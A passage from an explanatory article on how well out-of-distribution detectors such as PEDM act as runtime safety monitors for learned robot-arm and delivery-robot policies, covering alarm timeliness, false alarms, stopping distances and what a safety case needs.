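All three detectors did well by the usual measure, AUROC, averaging 0.89 to 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen step from a changed task gets a higher warning score than one from the normal task. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

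To find out what this meant for safety, Haider and colleagues replayed every episode that had ended in an accident. The fallback was to stop moving the arm. They tried it one step before the accident, then two steps, and so on, until they found the last moment at which stopping would have prevented it. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before that moment.

| Change | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable by stopping | Accidents with a timely PEDM alarm |
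|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% |

PEDM averaged 65 percent across the five changes, and the other two detectors averaged 52 and 55 percent. Converted back to episodes, PEDM's results amount to a timely alarm for about 122 of the 198 accidents. This may overstate how many accidents it would have prevented, because the search ended at the last safe moment and didn't test whether stopping at the time of the alarm would also have worked.

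The heavy box shows why detection can be late. The detectors received positions and movements but not weight, so a heavy box looked normal until the arm tried to lift it. On average, the arm had to stop about 19 steps before the accident.

With the moving box, stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 accidents, no matter how early it happened, presumably because the box kept moving. Even a perfect detector would not have prevented the other 41. Stopping was a safe fallback only if everything around the arm stayed still, which is a poor assumption for a street.

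The detectors also raised alarms in 81 to 85 percent of the changed episodes that ended without an accident. Many of these alarms correctly detected a change that the policy could handle, because the detectors measured only whether a situation was unfamiliar, not whether it was dangerous.

Haider and colleagues set each threshold so that 1 percent of steps in the normal task would trigger an alarm. For a delivery robot that makes five decisions a second, this would mean three false alarms a minute on familiar streets. Rotman and colleagues handed over control only after several warnings in a row, which reduces false alarms but also delays true ones.

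### Whether newer detectors do better

Newer studies test detectors more strictly. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine. They compared scores from faulty flights with scores from normal flights at the same timestep. Many detectors' scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, and this drift can be mistaken for a sign of a fault. Correcting for it lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, little better than guessing.

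PEDM ranked first, with an average AUROC of 0.87, but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 steps during faults that lasted 334 steps, counting flights without an alarm as 334. PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights in which the main engine responded abnormally. Its threshold was the highest score it had given on a set of normal flights, which kept false alarms rare but let most faults continue for a long time. A detector based on recent patterns in the sensor data ranked second and took 49 steps on average.

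The same researchers reported better results in November. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Their own detector achieved the best AUROC, 0.958. It combined a forward model, which predicted the next state, with a backward model, which inferred the previous state. The backward model added no measurable benefit, so the researchers recommend using the forward model alone.

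Much of the improvement came from averaging the warning score over the last 20 steps. For a robot that makes five decisions a second, that is four seconds of driving. A moderate fault may therefore take a few seconds to raise the average enough. With a threshold that caught 95 percent of the steps after a fault began, the detector also flagged 12.8 percent of normal steps, or about 38 a minute for this robot. A company could choose a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, because a handover needs only one timely alarm. But neither benchmark includes a fallback, so the results don't show how many accidents such alarms would prevent.

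### When the handover causes the accident

The distance a robot travels between the start of a problem and a complete stop is

speed × detection delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot usually needs 1.1 metres to stop. If snow cuts its braking to a third, it needs 3.4 metres, and a four-second detection delay adds another 6. The company would therefore have to show that the robot can travel more than 9 metres safely after reaching the snow, under a policy that was never trained on snow. It could reduce that distance by limiting the robot's speed everywhere, whether or not the monitor works.

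False alarms can cause accidents too. Suppose that in 100,000 trips the robot meets 100 unfamiliar situations that would each end in an accident. The monitor detects 60 of them in time, and the fallback prevents 50 accidents, leaving 50. The monitor also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other trips, or about 1,000. If one false alarm in 100 causes an accident, perhaps because the robot stops suddenly on a crossing, the total is 60 accidents, fewer than the 100 without the monitor. If one in ten does, the total is 150, and the robot would be safer without the monitor.

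A safety case therefore needs evidence of how the fallback performs in the situations where it would take over. A hand-written controller may work perfectly when the robot starts in the middle of the pavement but fail when the robot starts halfway off a kerb. The learned policy's actions determine where the robot is when the alarm sounds, so the developer should test the handover again after retraining the policy, even if the fallback hasn't changed.

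Haider and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to certify only the recovery system and leave the learned component uncertified. The appeal is that a simple recovery controller is much easier to check than a neural network. But the controller helps only if a monitor activates it in time, so the safety case then depends on the monitor, which usually learned what is normal from the same incomplete data as the policy. The company can avoid this problem for gaps it already knows about. If its logs contain no snow, it can check the weather forecast and keep the robots indoors when snow is expected, which is more reliable than depending on a network to detect unusual pavement.

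Researchers can test a monitor only on conditions they have thought of, and better detectors won't remove this limit on the evidence about unknown gaps. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their five changes stopped being truly unknown once they had defined them. A company can reduce this problem by keeping the test conditions secret from the people who build the monitor, as AMLAS does with verification data. It can also record every near miss in service that came without an alarm, since each one reveals a condition that both the training and the monitor missed.
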